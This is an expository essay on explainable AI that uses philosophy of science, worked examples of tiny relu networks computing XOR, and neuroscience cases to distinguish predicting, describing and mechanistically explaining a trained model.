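# Prediction, description and explanation as distinct goals in explaining machine learning systems

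## What is known and unknown about a trained model

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. A bank that wants to estimate which applicants will repay a loan can collect records of its past loans, choose a type of program with adjustable numbers, and use a fitting procedure to change those numbers until the program's estimates agree with the records. The result is a trained model. Even if it works well, the people who built it may be unable to say why it rates one applicant a good risk and another a bad one. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for answering such questions.

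It is less clear what would count as an answer. One person may know enough about a model to predict its outputs. Another may have a mathematical description of it, meaning a formula or law that relates its quantities. A third may know its mechanism, meaning the internal parts whose operations and organisation together turn inputs into outputs. A correct account of the mechanism is a mechanistic explanation, and philosophers of science disagree over whether prediction or description ever explains anything without one.

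Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, trace the contrast between describing and explaining back to Aristotle, who separated "knowledge that" from "knowledge why". They report that Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem judged physical theories by descriptive adequacy rather than explanatory power. XAI research has inherited the contrast but does not always observe it. Mattioli and colleagues quote one definition of the field that covers the mechanisms behind a model's decisions, the mathematical link between its inputs and outputs, and the understanding of why it decides as it does. The definition treats these as if having one meant having the others.

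In *Towards a common theory of explanation for artificial and biological intelligence*, Thompson argues that neuroscientists and AI researchers should distinguish description from explanation because researchers who believe they are already explaining will not spend time finding out how to explain. Description is no less important than explanation, since nobody can explain a phenomenon before establishing that it exists.

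### A function with adjustable numbers

A mathematical function assigns an output to each input. A neural network is a function made of many small, very similar pieces called units. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) defines a unit as a piece that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation.

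The rectified linear unit, or relu, is perhaps the most common choice for that last step, and also the simplest. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so relu(z) = max(z, 0). For example, a unit in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. Inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 produce a sum of 0.87, which relu leaves unchanged. If the bias were −0.5, the sum would be −0.13, so the activation would be 0 and the unit would contribute nothing to later steps.

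Networks consist of layers of units, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, although the network's owner can inspect them. Except in very small networks, nobody chooses the weights by hand. The engineer chooses the arrangement of layers, the training examples and a measure of error. An algorithm then works backwards from the errors to calculate how each weight should change to reduce them, changes it slightly, and repeats. When the engineer stops this process, the weights and the function they define stay fixed.

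Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight, run any input through it, and record every activation. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) acknowledges that deep (many-layered) networks are "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense, even with billions of weights.

### Two networks with the same table

Two networks small enough to check by hand make the three kinds of knowledge easier to tell apart. Both take two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and return 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, such a unit in effect draws one straight line through the plane of inputs, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A network built from units like this therefore needs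 an intermediate step to compute XOR, and more than one such step would work.

Network A: relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B: relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Each network has two hidden units, one for each relu, and an output that adds their activations together with weights of 1 and −2 in A, and of 1 and 1 in B. (Jurafsky and Martin work through a network with A's hidden units and weights. Theirs applies relu once more at the output, which changes nothing here because no output is negative.)

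| x1 | x2 | A, first unit | A, second unit | A, output | B, first unit | B, second unit | B, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | relu(0) = 0 | relu(−1) = 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 | relu(0) = 0 | relu(0) = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | relu(1) = 1 | relu(0) = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | relu(−1) = 0 | relu(1) = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | relu(1) = 1 | relu(0) = 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 | relu(1) = 1 | relu(−1) = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
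| 1 | 1 | relu(2) = 2 | relu(1) = 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 | relu(0) = 0 | relu(0) = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two output columns agree in every row, so a person who has memorised them can predict either network without error but cannot tell which one is running. The formulas agree on these four inputs but differ on some others. The hidden units also do different jobs. In A, the first unit counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at 0 unless both are on, when its weight of −2 cancels the count of 2 and corrects the one case that counting alone gets wrong. In B, the first unit responds only when x1 is on and x2 is off, the second responds only when x2 is on and x1 is off, and the output adds the two. Silencing a unit therefore produces a different fault in A than in B.

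The hidden activations also carry different information. In A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the activations 1 and 0, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so the hidden layer does not show which of the two inputs was on. B's hidden layer does show which input was on when only one was, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce the activations 0 and 0, so it does not show whether neither input was on or both were.

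A mathematical description of B need not mention any of this, including the detectors. For every pair of numbers, B's output equals |x1 − x2|, the distance between its inputs.

The jobs of the units in A and B are easy to find because the networks are tiny and their weights were chosen to make the jobs plain. In a trained network, they may not be as easy to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively for algorithms it might be carrying out. They take a mechanistic explanation to state what the algorithm is and where in the network it sits. They tested each candidate algorithm by setting internal values from outside and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. They tried only two candidates, and both passed perfectly, each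 at several places in the same network. This is a harder situation than that of A and B, where two mechanisms share a table, because several incompatible accounts fit a single network with one set of weights, even given a full record of its activations. The result may show only that the test is too lenient, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique.

### Readable and still opaque

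Engineers and philosophers call trained networks opaque even when the owner can inspect every number. Most attempts to explain this start from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which is about computer simulations. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if, given the kind of agent it is, the agent could not know them all.

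Under this definition, whether a process is opaque depends on who is studying it. Networks A and B are opaque to a person who has only the output columns, but presumably not to anyone who has followed the working. The definition requires knowledge of only the relevant elements. Humphreys left open which elements those are. He remarks in a note that this depends on the kind of process, and that even in a mathematical proof, a step one reader needs is trivial to another. He borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg: a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a "mountain of computer tape", and the investigator would still have to find turbulence or temperature in it. Similarly, someone with a printout of a large network's weights would still have to find the relevant elements in it.

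Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies the definition to machine learning and counts an element as relevant for an agent if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. Developers usually have the weights, he observes, but are often the first to ask for further explanations, which suggests that they lack something else. Many networks learn to represent abstract properties of their training data in ways that do not correspond neatly to individual weights, and knowing those representations then matters more than knowing the weights. Whether the complete set of weights still explains a network is disputed. What is relevant also depends on who is asking. In Zednik's example of a model that assesses loans, a bank teller needs to know what format to use for a date of birth, a rejected applicant wants to know which facts about her counted, and an engineer needs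 to know which internal variables would have to change.

The word "know" raises a second difficulty. *Grounds for trust* (2019) uses Humphreys' definition to analyse it in terms of access and surveyability: whether an agent can get at the steps that justify a result, and whether the agent can take them in. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the weights of a trained network as open to inspection but not surveyable. Network A has nine weights and biases, counting the zeros, and a reader can keep them all in mind. No reader can do that for a network with a billion of them, though it performs the same kind of arithmetic.

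*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies Kathleen Creel's levels of transparency to networks. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that take the system from input to output, and structural transparency is knowledge of how its parts implement those rules. For Network A, the rule is to count the active inputs and correct the count when both are on, and the structure is how the first and second units divide that work. According to the paper, both kinds of transparency are missing in deep networks, and it is impossible to identify the rules. "Impossible" is probably too strong. Zednik reads Humphreys' notion of possibility as a practical one that depends on an agent's time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce what nobody can know.

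Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts in Humphreys' line trace opacity to some limitation of the agent, such as missing skill, a failure to follow best practice, or human nature itself, when some opacity has another source. The plain definition survives this objection because it specifies who lacks knowledge but not why; only the definition of essential opacity refers to the agent's nature. Humphreys himself later attributed part of the problem to the networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that he spoke of their "representational opacity", and that he and Alvarado had earlier asked whether some representations might remain permanently unknowable because their features match no familiar linguistic concept. If a unit responded to something for which no language has a word, an investigator could record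 its activation on every input and still be unable to say what it detects.

### What there is to explain

A request to explain a model is incomplete until it specifies the phenomenon to be explained. Mattioli and colleagues note that in science this may be a single event, a general law or a statistical regularity. XAI makes a roughly similar distinction between local methods, which address one prediction, and global methods, which address the whole model. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for trained models.

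Suppose that the bank's model gives an applicant a high risk score of 0.794. The applicant wants an explanation of that single output. A regulator may have noticed a pattern of behaviour across many outputs, in which the model tends to rate people born abroad as riskier. An engineer might ask about a capacity, such as how the model can tell good risks from bad ones at all. Somebody else may ask about the outcome of training, and want to know why these past loans produced a model that relies on place of birth when it could have relied on something else.

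The two small networks show that explaining a single output, a pattern in the outputs and a capacity can require very different answers. For the input (1, 1), A outputs 0 because its second unit cancels the count, while B outputs 0 because neither detector responds. Both networks also show a pattern, which is that swapping x1 and x2 never changes the output. In A this is because both hidden units receive only the sum of the inputs, which does not depend on their order. In B the swap exchanges the activations of the two hidden units, and the output gives both the same weight. An explanation of the capacity to compute XOR has to cover all four rows of the truth table. Knowing only that B's detectors stay at 0 when both inputs are on explains one output, but not how B ever returns a 1.

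People may ask different questions about the same phenomenon. Zednik takes four from David Marr, whose account of explanation in cognitive science separates what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where. In the loan example, a description of what the model does gives the risk score for each combination of entries. "Why" here concerns something outside the model, a regularity among borrowers that the scores track. "How" and "where" concern the model's internals.

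The outcome of training needs separate treatment because explaining it would require a history. Following the philosopher Ernest Nagel, Mattioli and colleagues list a genetic pattern of explanation, which sets out the sequence of events leading from an earlier system to a later one. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* calls the procedure for training a network transparent. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) maintains that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns, and distinguishes this "learning opacity" from the "prediction opacity" of the finished function. These claims are compatible, because an engineer can know the rule by which each weight changes without knowing why thousands of applications of the rule to these particular data produced this particular function. Similarly,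 someone could know that a trained network counts its inputs, as A does, without knowing why training produced a counter rather than a pair of detectors.

Repeatedly training the same network produces different solutions of about equal quality, so Thompson argues that characterising the exact function from one run is not very informative. This is reasonable if the goal is to explain what a given kind of training generally produces. It is much less reasonable if the goal is to explain the rejected applicant's score, which came from one particular function.

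### The model and the world

Scientists who train a model are often less interested in the model than in what it models. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and complain that research on interpretation often conflates the two. They imagine a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language and mathematical skills are related. She has data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, and begins with a straight line, in which the predicted mathematics grade is 10.46 plus 0.77 times the amount by which a pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. Both numbers are about pupils. 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese, and 0.77 is the strength of the association between the grades.

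Laura then fits a three-layer neural network to all the attributes in the data, and the mean squared error on pupils held out for testing falls from 16.0 to 8.9. Some of that gain presumably comes from the extra attributes, since the straight line used only one. But she can no longer interpret the individual weights. A high value for one weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network, and the weight doesn't correspond to any fact about pupils.

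A weight that corresponds to nothing about the pupils cannot, on its own, help explain their grades, but it may still be a necessary part of what makes the network return an 11 for a particular pupil.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that Laura stop interpreting single weights and treat the whole model as her representation of the pupils. She can then ask how the predicted mathematics grade varies with the Portuguese grade among pupils like those in the data. If the model predicts well, she may learn that the two grades rise together among such pupils, but she cannot learn what causes this without further assumptions. An audit does not depend on the model's accuracy in this way. A network that predicts grades badly also has a mechanism, and an engineer has to examine that mechanism to find out why the predictions go wrong.

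## Whether predicting a system explains it

An engineer who can predict every output of a network might claim to have explained it. The best-known philosophical account of explanation once supported something close to this claim. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then climbs. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands considerably more than the glass, and the column rises.

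Hempel and Oppenheim treat the explanation of the mercury's behavior as an argument. Some of its premises are general laws, such as the laws of how mercury and glass expand. The others state the initial conditions, such as that the tube contained mercury and went into hot water. The conclusion is a sentence describing what the mercury did. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for a sound explanation: the conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the derivation must depend on general laws, the premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and the premises must be true.

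Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and that the difference between them is "of a pragmatic character" and depends on whether the person giving the argument already knows the outcome. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It implies that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel later kept the claim that explanations are potential predictions, but he did not endorse the converse.

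The claim that a complete explanation would have made the event predictable has some force. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed. Hempel and Oppenheim regard this explanation as incomplete because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

### Predictions from shadows and epicycles

Ordinary examples count against the converse claim that predicting something explains it. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer, though the barometer does not cause the storm. Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, adds that a person can predict the height of a tide from the debris left on the beach by the previous one. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, imagines someone who predicts the sunrise from a model of a rooster's daily rhythms.

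The flagpole example, which appears alongside the barometer in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, relies on a law. It therefore avoids an objection that a defender of the symmetry thesis could make to the earlier predictions, that they rely on rough regularities instead of the laws Hempel and Oppenheim asked for. If the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole casts a shadow 10 metres long, the pole is 10 metres tall. The height follows by trigonometry from true premises, including the law that light travels in straight lines. But nobody would say the pole is that tall because of its shadow. Using the same trigonometry to derive the shadow's length from the pole's height does explain the shadow. The two arguments have the same form, so something other than form must make one of them explanatory. The encyclopedia entry concludes that explanation seems to track causation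 more than it tracks the ability to predict.

Ptolemy's astronomy is a different case because its models describe the planets themselves. A barometer allows a prediction about the weather because it responds to the same conditions, and a shadow is an effect of the pole. Ptolemy's models represent each planet's path with circles that move on other circles, and astronomers could use them to work out where a planet would appear in the night sky. Craver remarks that nobody believes this apparatus explains why the planets move. A person who can predict a neural network from its past outputs is in a position more like Ptolemy's than the sailor's. They have described the right system without confusing a cause with an effect, but only its outward behavior.

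Craver and Siegel (2024), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, also think that philosophers should distinguish two questions. One is whether a law that merely records a regularity can explain anything, and they think some such laws do. The other is whether a model that captures only a system's behaviour explains that behaviour. They accuse James Woodward and Michael Rescorla, two critics of the mechanistic view, of confusing these questions.

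### Same outputs, different insides

Craver calls what Ptolemy's models achieve phenomenal adequacy. The target system computes a function, which he calls its input-output mapping. A modeller builds some other procedure, in equations, software or wood, and pairs its inputs and outputs with those of the target. The model is phenomenally adequate if its mapping is similar enough to the target's for the modeller's needs.

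This standard becomes harder to meet as a modeller counts more inputs, such as fatigue or damage, and more outputs, such as heat or glucose use, because each addition rules out some models that would otherwise have passed. But Craver holds that phenomenal adequacy and explanatory force can vary independently. A slide rule can reproduce a person's skill at multiplication, though most people do not multiply that way. A machine made of Tinkertoy parts can play unbeatable noughts and crosses, but its gears do not explain how people play.

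These examples support a general argument:

1. Systems that work differently inside can have the same input-output mapping.
2. A statement of the mapping is equally true of all of them.
3. An account of how one particular system works must be true of the inside of that system.
4. Therefore, a correct statement of the mapping is not, on its own, an account of how that system works.

Networks A and B, the two small networks that compute exclusive or, illustrate the first premise as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. On other inputs, their outputs can differ. At (0.5, 0.5), A returns relu(1) − 2·relu(0) = 1, while B returns 0. At (2, 0), A returns relu(2) − 2·relu(1) = 0, while B returns 2. A person who had only the two output columns could therefore tell which network was running by trying a few more inputs. This might suggest that a correct mapping over enough inputs would leave only one possible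 mechanism.

It would not. Consider a third network, C, with a single hidden unit and two connections that run straight from the inputs to the output:

Network C: 2·relu(x1 − x2) + x2 − x1

If x1 is larger than x2, C outputs x1 − x2. Otherwise its relu is 0 and it outputs x2 − x1. C therefore returns the distance between its inputs for every pair of numbers, as B does, so the two networks can't be distinguished by varying only the inputs. Both networks contain a unit that computes relu(x1 − x2). If an engineer silences that unit and enters (1, 0), B returns 0 and C returns −1. She could not have predicted these results from even a complete list of the original networks' inputs and outputs.

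The argument's conclusion covers only explanations of how a system works. The mapping may be enough for someone who wants a different sort of explanation. Most of the dispute is over whether other sorts exist.

### A perfect copy

Suppose that an engineer at the bank copies every weight of the loan model to a second computer. She can now predict the original's scores without error by entering applicants' details into the copy. The argument about shared mappings does not apply to the copy, because it matches the original's internal computation as well as its outputs. But if she did not understand why the original gave an applicant a score of 0.794, she still does not understand it after making the copy.

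Chirimuuta (2020) makes this point about brains in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, arguing that a model that simply copied the brain's features would be no easier to comprehend than the brain. She draws on the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who imagined an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly without indicating how. They denied that it would be a scientific theory, because scientists want to grasp how predictions come about. De Regt's test is whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculations. The engineer cannot do this with the copy, because she has to run it to find out what it will do.

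The copy is still useful to her because she can silence its units or alter its weights without interfering with the bank's business, and whatever she discovers will also hold for the original. Any explanation she reaches will consist of what she learned from those experiments, and she could have learned the same things from the original. A surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to the outputs of a complex one, may be easier to understand than the copy, but unlike the copy, it may not work in the same way as the original.

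### What-if questions and control

Someone can accept all of this and still hold that predicting a system well amounts to explaining it. Craver admits that more examples will not persuade such a person, who can always insist that Ptolemy did explain the motion of the planets.

Gervais discusses a position of this kind, called predictivism, among defenders of dynamical models in cognitive science. These models use equations to describe how a system's state changes over time. Their defenders argue that the models make testable predictions, that they also predict what would happen in circumstances that have not occurred, and that one model can often cover several different phenomena. Gervais thinks that none of this makes the models explanatory. Barometers also yield testable predictions. A law that covers hypothetical cases still leaves open why the law holds, and a model's fit to other systems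 does not explain the behaviour of this one. A predictivist would probably be unmoved by the point about laws, since that point assumes that explaining a system includes saying why its laws hold. Gervais goes on to defend some of these models on other grounds, related to understanding.

Craver argues that explanations are more useful than merely adequate models to people who want to control a system. He borrows a measure of explanatory power from Woodward: a better explanation lets people answer more questions about how the outcome would differ if conditions differed. People can answer some of these questions with a model that only summarises a phenomenon. A model of what produces the phenomenon also lets them work out when the summary would stop being true. Someone who knows only that B returns the distance between its inputs can say what would happen if x1 were 5, but not what would happen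 if one of the hidden units failed.

Craver also appeals to Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees, which can use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. Povinelli put a small trap in the bottom of the tube, to one side of the peanut. Only three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick from the end furthest from the peanut, which kept the peanut out of the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, these three kept choosing the far end. They had apparently learned a rule about which end to use without learning anything about how the trap worked. This is weaker support than Craver suggests. With the trap on top, inserting the stick from either end would have worked, so following the rule did the chimpanzees no harm. A test in which the old rule lost them the peanut would have been more convincing evidence that knowing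 how a mechanism works is useful.

The appeal to what-if questions also gives the predictivist considerable support. If a predictor stays accurate when the inputs change, it can be used to answer what-if questions about inputs, so it has some explanatory power by Woodward's measure. Chirimuuta accepts this for neural networks that predict how brain cells respond to new images, which can be used to find out how a cell would have responded to a different image. She leaves open whether Woodward's account also requires someone to spell out how the response depends on the image, a requirement these networks would not meet.

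Explanation and control are also less closely connected than Craver's reply suggests. In 2019 the neuroscientists Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a deep network to predict how neurons in the visual system would respond to unfamiliar images, and presented this as a method for controlling groups of neurons. According to Chirimuuta, they propose to measure understanding of the brain by the ability to control it. By that measure, a network that no one understands could give its users an understanding of the brain. She thinks this changes the meaning of "understanding".

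Craver's argument still holds in a weaker form, which is that knowing a system's mechanism lets someone control it in ways that prediction alone does not. An applicant who can predict the loan model's score can choose which details to change to get a better one. But an engineer who wants to edit the weights so that the model stops relying on place of birth has to know which weights are responsible, and she can't learn that from accurate predictions of the score.

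### When the false model predicts better

The barometer and the rooster are cases of prediction without explanation. Statisticians also know the reverse problem, in which a model closer to the truth predicts less accurately. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, complains that researchers in many disciplines use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation and assume that a model with high explanatory power will also predict well. Yarkoni (2017) describes the same assumption in psychology, where researchers tend to expect that the model closest to the mental processes behind a behaviour will also best predict future behaviour.

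In lecture slides, Shmueli (2019) describes an explanatory model as one that tests or measures a causal effect for the average member of a population. A predictive model supplies values for new individuals, and a descriptive model measures how variables are distributed or correlated. Researchers with different goals choose different methods. According to Del Giudice (2024), classical statistical procedures are designed to represent causal relations correctly and estimate their strength with as little bias as possible, but newer methods built for prediction often do better on cases outside the original data.

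The reason lies in a standard breakdown of a model's expected error. Suppose that an outcome equals some true function of the inputs plus random noise, and that a researcher fits a model to a sample and uses it to predict new outcomes. Then:

expected squared error = variance of the noise + (bias)² + variance of the model

The noise is the part of the outcome that the inputs do not determine, and no model can remove it. The bias is the gap between the true function and the fitted model's average prediction over many samples. The variance measures how much the model's prediction would change from one sample to the next. A model with the wrong form usually has some bias, while a model with the right form may have none but tends to have a larger variance if it has more quantities to estimate from the same data.

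Suppose that pupils' mathematics grades depend on two uncorrelated attributes, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first changes the grade by 2 points per unit and the second by 0.5 points, and the noise has a variance of 16. One researcher fits a model with both attributes, which is the correct form. Another leaves out the second attribute. Assume for simplicity that both know the average grade and predict new grades for pupils with the same attributes as those in the sample. Leaving out the second attribute adds a squared bias of 0.5² = 0.25. Each estimated effect adds 16 divided by the number of pupils to the variance of the predictions.

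| Pupils in the sample | Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both attributes (true form) | 16 | 0 | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| 20 | First attribute only | 16 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 17.05 |
| 200 | Both attributes (true form) | 16 | 0 | 0.16 | 16.16 |
| 200 | First attribute only | 16 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 16.33 |

With 20 pupils, the false model predicts better, because the second attribute matters so little that estimating its effect from a small sample adds more error than ignoring it. With 200 pupils, the true model predicts better. The course notes *Prediction*, which draw on Shmueli, include small samples and left-out variables with little range among the conditions that favour the smaller model.

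This does not refute the claim that Hempel kept. A researcher who knew the exact size of both effects would have an expected error of 16, the lowest possible for any model. But researchers have to estimate these sizes, so they cannot assume that the model that predicts best is closest to the truth. Good predictions are still evidence about a model's form, and that evidence gets stronger as the sample grows.

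### Networks that predict neurons

Neuroscientists now face this problem in practice, because deep networks predict the activity of some brain cells better than any model written by hand. Chirimuuta compares several generations of such models.

One group of models decodes activity in the motor cortex, a brain area involved in movement, so that a patient can steer a robotic arm or a cursor through implanted electrodes. An early method, the population vector algorithm of 1986, assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most strongly when the person intends to move that way. The algorithm adds up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire faster. If a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires rapidly and one whose preferred direction is left fires moderately, the predicted movement is down and somewhat to the left. Some of the method's assumptions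 are false, including that preferred directions are spread evenly over the neurons. Even so, researchers used simple linear decoders of this kind for nearly three decades. More recently, a group led by Krishna Shenoy trained a recurrent network (one with feedback loops) to do the decoding. It was faster and more accurate than the best linear decoder they compared it with, but its builders cannot describe even roughly how it relates firing rates to movement.

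Models of vision have a similar history. In early ones, certain cells add up the light in some parts of their field of view and subtract the light in others. These models predict responses to dots and bars fairly well, but fail on photographs. In 2016, researchers in Surya Ganguli's laboratory trained a network on the responses of cells in the retina to 25 minutes of moving images. A version trained only on random flicker, like the picture on an untuned television, still predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well. Earlier models could not generalise in this way.

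Chirimuuta argues that these cases involve a trade-off between prediction and understanding. The networks are accurate because they approximate the complicated function that the neurons compute, and that complexity makes them hard to understand. She thinks better tools for analysing networks will not remove the trade-off, because even a network's full equation would have too many terms for a scientist to see how changing one of them would affect the result. Scientists who use such a network can predict the neurons' responses but do not learn why the neurons compute this function rather than another.

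Chirimuuta's argument covers only networks that researchers use as mathematical instruments, whose units do not stand for neurons. It also implies that a scientist may understand the brain better through a false model than through an accurate one, which mechanists will dislike but she accepts. She does not claim that the older models are mechanistic explanations, since they do not describe how the cells produce their responses either.

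Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that there is any such trade-off in principle. They agree that a simple model is easier to understand than a complex one. But neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and they don't necessarily learn more about it from a model that is easier to understand. Suppose a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds two quantities, and he can calculate it perfectly in his head. Alice's model gives all five factors different weights, but she makes arithmetic mistakes and always forgets the fifth. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner credit her with a better understanding of the behaviour, all else being equal.

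This example will not convince anyone who sides with Chirimuuta, because it measures understanding by accuracy of prediction, and the dispute is about whether that measure is fair. Alice also knows which factors matter and roughly how much. People who use a trained network usually lack that knowledge until someone has analysed the network, and Crook and Kästner accept that the analysis may be laborious.

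In a 2022 study of working memory, Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory over a delay. Only some of the networks had a mechanism for short-term changes in the strength of their connections. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with the mechanism got worse more gradually when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers answered a what-if question about a component without writing out the function that either network computes. The comparison gives some support to the hypothesis that the brain relies on a similar mechanism, which they could not have obtained by building only one network and checking its predictions.

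Sullivan (2022) also denies that complexity is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a deep network. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Machine learning models are especially prone to it because data drive their construction, whereas more traditional models begin with a theory or hypothesis (Sullivan, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*). A scientist who starts from a hypothesis about the target has at least some idea of what each part of the model is meant to represent.

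Independent evidence about the target is necessary, but it cannot replace all knowledge of the model. In a later restatement, Sullivan writes that the higher-level features a model relies on are what matter, not the details of how it works inside. A scientist has to know what those features are to look for evidence that they matter in the world, and accurate predictions alone do not reveal them. Sullivan's argument is also about using a model to understand something else. An engineer who audits the bank's loan model wants to explain the model's own behaviour, so she has no separate target to link it to, and she may need the very details that Sullivan sets aside.

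In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) reads Sullivan as regarding machine learning models as similar to toy models, which show only how a phenomenon could come about until scientists reduce the link uncertainty. Jensen proposes treating machine learning models as phenomenological models instead. That would put them closer to Ptolemy's circles, which were useful to astronomers whether or not anything in the heavens corresponded to them.

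Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask, without qualification, whether deep neural networks (DNNs) explain vision, and they offer five guidelines. Researchers should define what they mean by explanation. They should name the aspect of vision they want to explain, since colour vision and object recognition may need different models. They should specify which features of the network they attribute to the brain. They should ask how much explanatory information the network provides, because a single model rarely explains anything completely. And if they think an explanation has to be intelligible, they should specify what people need to understand, and which people. Chirimuuta and her critics Crook and Kästner differ on this last point. She asks whether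 scientists can understand the model, while they ask whether the model helps scientists understand the brain.

The guideline about attributing features to the brain is the easiest to turn into an experiment. Many researchers believe that a network's successive layers correspond to successive areas along the visual pathway, though no one believes that a layer has as many units as the corresponding area has neurons. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have proposed criteria for when a mapping of this kind is good enough. Colaço and colleagues cite a test by Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love (2022), who mapped recorded brain activity onto the activations of a network's layers and examined how well the network then categorised images. If layers and areas matched in order, activity from an early visual area should have worked best in an early layer. Instead, even activity from early areas reproduced the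 network's performance only when Sexton and Love mapped it to a late layer. Colaço and colleagues count this against the claim that the layers match the areas, and they warn against inferring from a network's predictive success that it explains. A network could predict the activity of every area correctly and still process images in a different order from the brain.

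## Whether a formula or the full set of weights explains a system

Two formulas fit the small network B. The shorter one, |x1 − x2|, describes only B's behaviour. The longer one, relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1), also has one term for each of B's hidden units, so a reader can use it to work out what happens inside the network.

The longer formula describes B's inner workings only if someone adds that each relu stands for a unit. As algebra, it is equally true of network C, which has only one hidden unit. Craver makes a similar point about causes. The equation relating a pendulum's length to its period can be solved for either quantity, so a reader can't tell from the equation alone that the length determines the period rather than the reverse.

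### The lines of hydrogen

Glowing hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few sharply defined wavelengths, called lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fits them:

λ = 3645.6 · n² / (n² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in ångström (ten-billionths of a metre), and n is any whole number above 2. For n = 3, the fraction is 9/5, so the wavelength is about 6562 ångström, which is hydrogen's red line. For n = 4, the fraction is 16/12, and the wavelength is about 4861 ångström, a blue-green line. Hydrogen also has lines at the shorter wavelengths given by higher values of n, which get closer together as they approach 3645.6 ångström.

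Balmer's formula is a better predictor than a barometer or a rooster. It is precise, and it describes the gas itself. But Craver lists it with Ptolemy's circles as a model that predicts without explaining. The formula alone doesn't explain why n has to be a whole number, where the 4 comes from, or why the constant is 3645.6.

Niels Bohr answered these questions in 1913. In his model, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, called levels and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The atom emits visible light when its electron drops from level n to level 2, and the 4 in the formula is the square of that 2. Bohr could calculate the constant from known quantities, including the electron's mass and charge. His model also covers drops to other levels, which produce hydrogen's ultraviolet and infrared lines.

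In *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"* (2000), the philosopher Robert Cummins concluded from cases like this that psychological laws, which psychologists usually call "effects", specify what a science has to explain. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who hear the syllable "ba" while watching a face pronounce "ga" often report hearing "da". If a listener asks why she heard "da" and a psychologist replies that this was the McGurk effect, she learns that other people hear it too, but not why anyone does.

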